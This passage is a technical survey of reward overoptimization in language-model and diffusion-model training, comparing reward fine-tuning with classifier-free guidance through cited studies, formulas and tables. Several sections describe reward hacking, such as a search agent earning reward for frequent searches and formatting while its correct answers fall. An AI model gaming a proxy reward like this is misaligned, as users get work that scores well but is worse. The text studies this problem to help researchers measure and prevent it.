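Accuracy on a fixed test also poorly predicts how well a judge will work in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using judges that either reasoned before deciding or answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story model was better at its peak when trained with the judge that answered at once. With one reasoning judge, the story model's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and ended at 501.

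Those gold scores all come from other models, so tasks with known answers provide firmer evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, too low to signal a problem. That figure may be an average per token, which would make it not comparable with the values for whole responses above.

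### Loss of diversity

Reward training also tends to make a model's responses more alike, and this can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose that a question has two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and that wrong answers make up the rest. Both correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.6. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer's logit grows at the rate

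probability of the answer · (its reward − mean reward)

This is 0.16 for the first answer and 0.08 for the second, so the more common answer increases its lead even though both are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the mean reward leads to this kind of collapse, and that errors in the reward don't fully explain it. With a KL penalty, the ideal solution would keep the answers at their original ratio of 2 to 1, but training may not reach it.

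*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured diversity after each stage of training. On grade-school mathematics problems, where the reward came from checking the answer, reinforcement learning removed 37% of one model's original diversity. The responses still varied in wording but no longer in content. Supervised training on example responses was the only stage that removed more, so rewards are not the only cause. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, kept nearly all its diversity on story prompts, probably because its rewards didn't cover creative writing.

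Losing diversity can matter even on tasks where only correctness counts. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models solve fewer problems when given many attempts at each. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that early gains in accuracy use up the randomness of a model's outputs, and that accuracy stops improving once little randomness is left.

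Less diversity is therefore not in itself a sign of overoptimization. Overoptimization can also occur without a broad loss of diversity, as in the heavy-tailed example, where the proxy reward rises sharply while 99% of the responses stay as varied as before. The two did occur together in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the model trained on the full criteria had settled into template-like answers by the time its gold score was falling. The models trained on random subsets of the criteria stayed more varied.

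## Whether findings about guidance apply to reward overoptimization

Guidance would be a convenient stand-in for reward training because changing a guidance scale requires no retraining, whereas tuning one image model at one penalty strength can take hundreds of GPU-hours. There is some justification for using it this way, since both methods aim at exactly the same kind of distribution and both do damage when pushed too far. However, the damage often has different causes.

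### The same optimum

The optimum of reward training with a KL penalty of strength κ is the starting model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/κ) and normalized. This optimum is unique, by the same argument that showed that the tilted distribution gives the best tradeoff between gain and KL divergence.

If the starting model is p(x|c), the reward is log p(c|x), and the penalty κ is 1/s, then the factor exp(reward/κ) becomes p(c|x)^s and the optimum is the tilted distribution. A guidance scale of 7.5 means s = 6.5, which corresponds to a penalty of 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In the corgi example, a penalty of 0.5 should favour s = 2. The gain in reward minus half the KL divergence from the starting model is indeed higher at s = 2 (0.131) than at s = 1 (0.108) or s = 6.5 (0.054).

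The penalty depends on the starting model. If the penalty is measured from the unconditional model, the same tilted distribution is optimal for κ = 1/w instead of 1/s.

Metzer and colleagues note that reward fine-tuning and guidance aim for the same optimum, fine-tuning by retraining the model and guidance during sampling. Their result that each further gain requires giving up more than the last therefore holds for any reward, as long as the method reaches that optimum.

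### Narrowing without error

Most results showing that guidance reduces diversity assume the reward is accurate. In the corgi example, the beach scenes disappear even though the classifier is exact, and Chidambaram and colleagues prove that samples crowd together at the edge of a class even when the model's scores are exact.

A short formula separates this narrowing from overoptimization. If s = 1/κ is the strength of the tilt, then

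slope of mean true quality in s = covariance of true quality and reward

where the covariance is taken over the outputs of the tilted distribution. True quality rises while better outputs also tend to have higher rewards, and it peaks when that tendency disappears. If the reward is true quality, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative. Narrowing alone therefore can't lower the average quality of single outputs, however strong the tilt.

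FID first improves and then worsens as the guidance scale rises, much as gold reward rises and then falls in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. But FID can worsen just because the images are too alike, whereas gold reward is computed for each response separately, so repetition alone doesn't lower its average.

Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of overoptimization. The slides for Kim, Kim and Park's *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (2025) list low diversity among its signs, and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* mentions degraded diversity alongside unnatural, high-reward samples. Under that wider definition, guidance clearly causes overoptimization. The definition used here also requires true quality to fall.

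### Where guidance has a proxy

Overoptimization requires a reward that differs from what people want. Guidance can have such a reward even with a perfect network, because p(c|x) measures how strongly an image suggests the prompt, which may not be what users want.

Suppose 94% of a model's "corgi" pictures are the valid kinds from before, in the same proportions. Another 5% contain no corgi and have a classifier value of 0.05. The last 1% are posters with "CORGI" in large letters. The user doesn't want these, but they almost always go with this prompt, so their classifier value is 0.99.

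| Extra strength s | Mean log p(c\|x) | Valid pictures | Beach scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.57 | 94.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.3 | −0.28 | 98.2% | 6.5% |
| 6.5 | −0.12 | 96.3% | 0.03% |
| 20 | −0.09 | 87.5% | almost none |

The reward keeps rising as s increases, but the share of valid pictures peaks near s = 1.3 and then falls. This is overoptimization with exact scores. The loss of beach scenes is a separate effect, and most of it happens before quality falls much.

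The example suggests that guidance can exploit a proxy. The problem can be mild, though, since at the common guidance scale of 7.5 the model still produces more valid pictures than it did without guidance. One reason is that log p(c|x) can never exceed zero, whereas Kwa and colleagues' worst case, in which the model obtains rare, enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence, requires a reward with no upper limit.

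Real networks also make errors in estimating the score. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that strong enough guidance can turn even small score errors into samples outside the data distribution. This resembles a reward model failing on responses unlike its training data, because in both cases optimization leads to regions with few training examples.

The resemblance is limited because score errors make the sampler miss its target, whereas in overoptimization the method may reach a target that is wrong. The reward of the finished outputs helps to distinguish the two. If a ruined image has a low reward, the sampler probably failed, but if it has a high reward, the reward function is wrong.

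The remedies differ too. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the strongest guidance at which the sampling path doesn't swing away from the data and come back, which can be checked from the path alone. A reward model's mistakes don't show up in the path this way, so finding them takes a second, independent evaluator.

### Image models trained on rewards

Image generators can also be trained on learned rewards, so they are a useful intermediate case. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) first compared four such rewards with human judgments. They generated 27,500 images for 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt.

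They then measured how often each reward ranked a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt, where guessing would give 50%. On prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, CLIP scored 59.5% and BLIP-2, another general image-text model, scored 56.5%. ImageReward and PickScore, both trained on human preferences, scored 65.7% and 73.1%. All four are imperfect proxies, and CLIP and BLIP-2 are barely better than chance at counting.

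Choosing the best of 16, 64 or 256 images was enough to reveal overoptimization. Pictures chosen using BLIP-2 got worse as the number of candidates grew. Some chosen using ImageReward showed objects only partly in view, and some chosen using CLIP looked less realistic. The evidence is a handful of sample pictures, but it matters because the generator never changed, so fixed weights don't prevent overoptimization.

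The researchers' remedy, TextNorm, compares a picture's reward for the requested prompt with its rewards for similar prompts, such as "three dogs" when the request is for two:

new reward = exp(r/τ) / (exp(r/τ) + sum of exp(r′/τ) over the other prompts)

Here r is the reward for the requested prompt, each r′ is the reward for another prompt, and τ sets how sharp the comparison is. If the listed prompts are equally likely beforehand, the formula has the form of a classifier over them, which makes a learned reward more like the p(c|x) used in guidance. Combining this formula with averaging over two reward models raised the counting figure to 80.7%, although the researchers tuned its settings on the same benchmark.

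Human raters then compared models trained on these rewards. After supervised training on the highest-scoring images, the TextNorm model won about twice as many comparisons on matching the prompt, with similar image quality. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in matching the prompt was larger, but image quality suffered. The annotators' labels had mostly covered whether images matched the prompt, so the researchers suspect that the stronger training method improved prompt matching while making image quality worse.

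Many studies use another automatic score instead of human ratings. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and tests it with ImageReward, which was not used in training. This is a sensible check, though two reward models trained on similar human choices may make the same mistakes. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) instead plots FID against ImageReward after every 1,000 training steps, up to 5,000. It describes overoptimized images as blurry or oddly composed, but a loss of variety would also affect FID.

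The training procedure may cause part of the damage. Kim, Kim and Park aim to sample from the reward-tilted distribution without training, using sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many images in parallel, periodically copying those that seem headed for a high reward and dropping others. They report that this method matches or exceeds the rewards from fine-tuning while preserving diversity and performance on other rewards. If fine-tuned models do worse on these measures at the same reward, the target distribution can't be the only cause.

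*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes overoptimization to unreliable reward gradients and to the tendency of KL-penalised training to settle on a few kinds of output. The second explanation can only apply when training misses its optimum, because the optimum still produces every kind of output the starting model did, even if rarely. The paper's method searches for varied, high-reward samples during generation and then trains the model on them.

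But better sampling can't correct a wrong reward. In the poster example, a sampler that drew exactly from the tilted distribution would produce the same decline shown in the table.

### Guiding with a reward-trained model

A closer link between the two fields comes from putting a reward-trained model into the guidance formula:

guided prediction = original + w · (reward-trained − original)

If the trained model has reached the optimum for a penalty κ, the nominal target is the original model times exp(w · reward/κ), which is the optimum for a penalty of κ/w. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*. Raising w above 1 should therefore imitate training with a weaker penalty.

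They checked the formula on points along a line, with 70% of the data in a left cluster and 30% in a right one, and a reward of 0.1 times the position. With κ = 0.3, the formula gives the right cluster about 70% at w = 1 and 99% at w = 3. Their samples closely matched these predictions at the scales they tried.

On images, the results depend on what one measures. For a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to draw legible text, the accuracy of the text rose from 54.3% at w = 0 to 88.6% at w = 1 and 93.0% at w = 2.8. A separate score for visual appeal fell from 5.40 to 5.20 and then 5.00, so it dropped by the same amount in both steps, although accuracy rose by about 34 points in the first and only 4 in the second. On a test of object counts, colours and positions, the overall score peaked at 94.35% at w = 1.4, compared with 93.20% for the trained model alone.

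In another case, a model trained to make images that compress poorly reached a ratio of 1.35 at w = 1 and 1.43 at w = 1.6, but only 1.37 at w = 3. By the covariance formula, the mean reward can't fall as an ideal tilt gets stronger, so either the sampler missed the target or the trained model had not reached the optimum. Jin, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and add that some popular training methods don't have an optimum of this form.

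In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) made the comparison most directly relevant to whether the guidance findings transfer. They tuned Stable Diffusion XL separately at six penalty strengths, then tried to imitate each result by mixing the original model with the one tuned at strength 2,000. PickScore and HPS v2 are learned predictors of human preference, each averaged over 500 prompts.

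| Penalty strength | Mixing weight | PickScore, tuned | PickScore, mixed | HPS v2, tuned | HPS v2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |

Predicted preference peaks at a penalty of 1,000 or 2,000 and drops clearly at 500, where Manujith and colleagues describe the model as reward-hacked. The mixture reproduces that drop, which is good evidence that the findings about guidance transfer. But the mixture's PickScore has already fallen at 1,000, while the tuned model's has not. A developer who relied on the mixture would probably stop lowering the penalty too early.

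According to the paper, weights above 1 can make the variance of each sampling step invalid. An invalid variance can't explain the drop if the two models use the same variance, as its main theorem assumes, because the mixed variance is then the same at any weight. The more likely cause is that the predictions overshoot, as they do under ordinary guidance.

Weights below 1 move the hacked model back towards the original, which restored much of the detail and style of the model tuned at 2,000. This method requires access to the original model.

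### Guidance as policy improvement

Robot control offers a better measure of true quality, because a simulator can show whether the robot succeeded. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models as policies, which choose an action for each situation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average action, assuming the policy chooses all later actions.

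They prove that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by any non-negative function that never decreases with advantage can't make the policy worse. The proof is close to the covariance argument above. Because the function never decreases as advantage rises, weighting actions by it can't lower their average advantage. Applying this weighting in every situation therefore can't lower the total expected reward. Guidance at scale w raises the function to the power w, so the guarantee holds for every scale of zero or more.

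In the main experiment, the policy imitates recorded actions and is conditioned on a goal that the recording later reached. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the policy with and without the goal. The table gives success rates for some of the 24 tasks.

| Task | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 13% | 37% |
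| Handling several objects, from camera images | 25% | 40% |
| Walking a humanoid through a medium maze | 8% | 19% |
| Moving a point through a maze with teleporters | 46% | 41% |
| Moving two cubes, from camera images | 10% | 7% |

Average success rose on 17 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four. Many of the smaller changes, including all three falls, were within the variation between training runs. In a wider sweep, success generally grew with w, but on some tasks it declined once w passed a certain value. Frans and colleagues think the policy had probably moved too far from its data.

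That decline is consistent with the theorem, which compares each guided policy with the unguided one, not with more weakly guided ones. Advantages are calculated as if the old policy takes over after an action. The action that looks best under that assumption can miss a larger reward that the improved policy could have collected later. So even an exact advantage is only a proxy for what the new policy will achieve, and strong guidance towards high advantages can earn less reward than weaker guidance.

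The shared optimum doesn't explain the result of another of their experiments, in which the condition was whether an action's advantage was at least zero. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power changes nothing, so the ideal target is the same at every guidance scale w above zero. Changing w still improved performance in practice. Similarly, in Chidambaram and colleagues' example with two separate classes, the target stays fixed while guidance pushes samples away from the other class. Moving away from below-average actions may well help a robot, but this effect comes from the sampler and doesn't follow from the identity with reward training.

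The theorem also assumes correct advantages and exact sampling, and the tests took place only in simulation. When a network estimates advantages from recorded data, it tends to overestimate them for unfamiliar actions. Strong guidance towards high estimates then has the same weakness as training on a flawed proxy reward.

### Repeated updates

Guidance does not change the model, whereas reward training repeatedly changes the model that produces the next round of samples, so its effects can compound. Suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward and scores 1 point higher than all the others. At κ = 1/6.5, one tilt multiplies its odds by e^6.5, or about 665, which still leaves it below 0.1% of responses. If each tilted model becomes the starting model for the next round, the exploit makes up 31% of responses after the second round and 99.7% after the third.

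Applying the tilt three times is formally the same as applying one tilt three times as strong. In practice, though, a method that works from samples can reinforce the exploit only after sampling it. A few thousand samples from the original model would probably not contain the exploit, but the same number from the model that starts the second round would contain one or two examples. Each round therefore makes the exploit easier to find in the next. A KL penalty would limit the total tilt if it were measured from the original model, but not if it were measured from the latest one.

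Methods that retrain a model on guided outputs fall between guidance and reward optimization. In *ReGuide* (2026), a guided robot policy produces new attempts, which become training data for the next version of the policy. Results about a single guided model can't be expected to apply to the last version in such a series.

This is the best argument against transfer, but it points to a difference of degree. Best-of-n selection overoptimizes without changing the model's weights, both in the image tests above and in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require training, although training can make it much worse.

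### Lessons for language models

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves that the ideal models for different penalty strengths are all mixtures of the original model and one trained model, with their probabilities raised to different powers. Its method approximates these mixtures one token at a time. This is guidance on logits, with the trained model in place of the prompted one. Developers can use it to look for a promising penalty before they retrain.

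A steering vector added at the last layer fits the same formula, because its factor exp(λ · u·v) gives the optimum for a reward of u·v on the next token with a penalty of 1/λ. That reward is an incomplete measure of honesty or politeness, so a large λ is likely to overoptimize it. Steering at earlier layers is less closely comparable to reward training.

Several findings about guidance should also apply to reward overoptimization. Tilting a model more strongly toward a reward usually makes its outputs less diverse, even when the reward is right, so developers need to measure diversity separately from quality. Each further gain in reward requires more divergence from the starting model than the last. For both text and images, applying the tilt at each generation step generally doesn't produce the same distribution as tilting whole outputs, so a bad result doesn't prove that the reward was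 wrong. Sequential Monte Carlo can reduce this error for both. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) covers image models and diffusion language models.

The numerical results on guidance should not carry over to reward overoptimization. The best guidance scale for an image model depends on the model's score errors, its sampler and the metric, none of which has an equivalent in a reward model's mistakes. The drift of samples to the edge of a class comes from noise levels that ordinary language models don't have. Guidance experiments also can't be used to predict where gold reward will peak, because that depends on how the proxy's errors relate to quality among the outputs reached during training.

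### A test that would separate the causes

No study covered here compares all of these causes in one language model. A small experiment could do so with questions whose answers are short enough that every possible answer can be listed, perhaps 10,000 per question. Researchers could then calculate the tilted distribution exactly instead of sampling from it. They would set up the gold and proxy reward models as Gao and colleagues did.

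For each penalty strength, the researchers would compare three versions of the model: the exact optimum, a token-by-token mixture of the original and one trained model, and a model trained at that strength. They would run the comparison once with the gold reward and once with the proxy, recording gold reward, proxy reward, diversity and KL divergence each time.

When the target is the gold reward, the exact optimum can't get worse as the penalty weakens, so any decline in the other two versions would come from sampling or training. When the target is the proxy, a decline in the exact optimum would measure the proxy's faults, and the difference between the exact optimum's curve and the trained models' curve would show how much training adds to the decline. If the two curves peak at about the same penalty, developers could replace most training runs with sweeps of the penalty during sampling,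 which take less compute. If the trained models decline much earlier, or settle on answers that the original model almost never gave, developers would have to study overoptimization in trained models directly.
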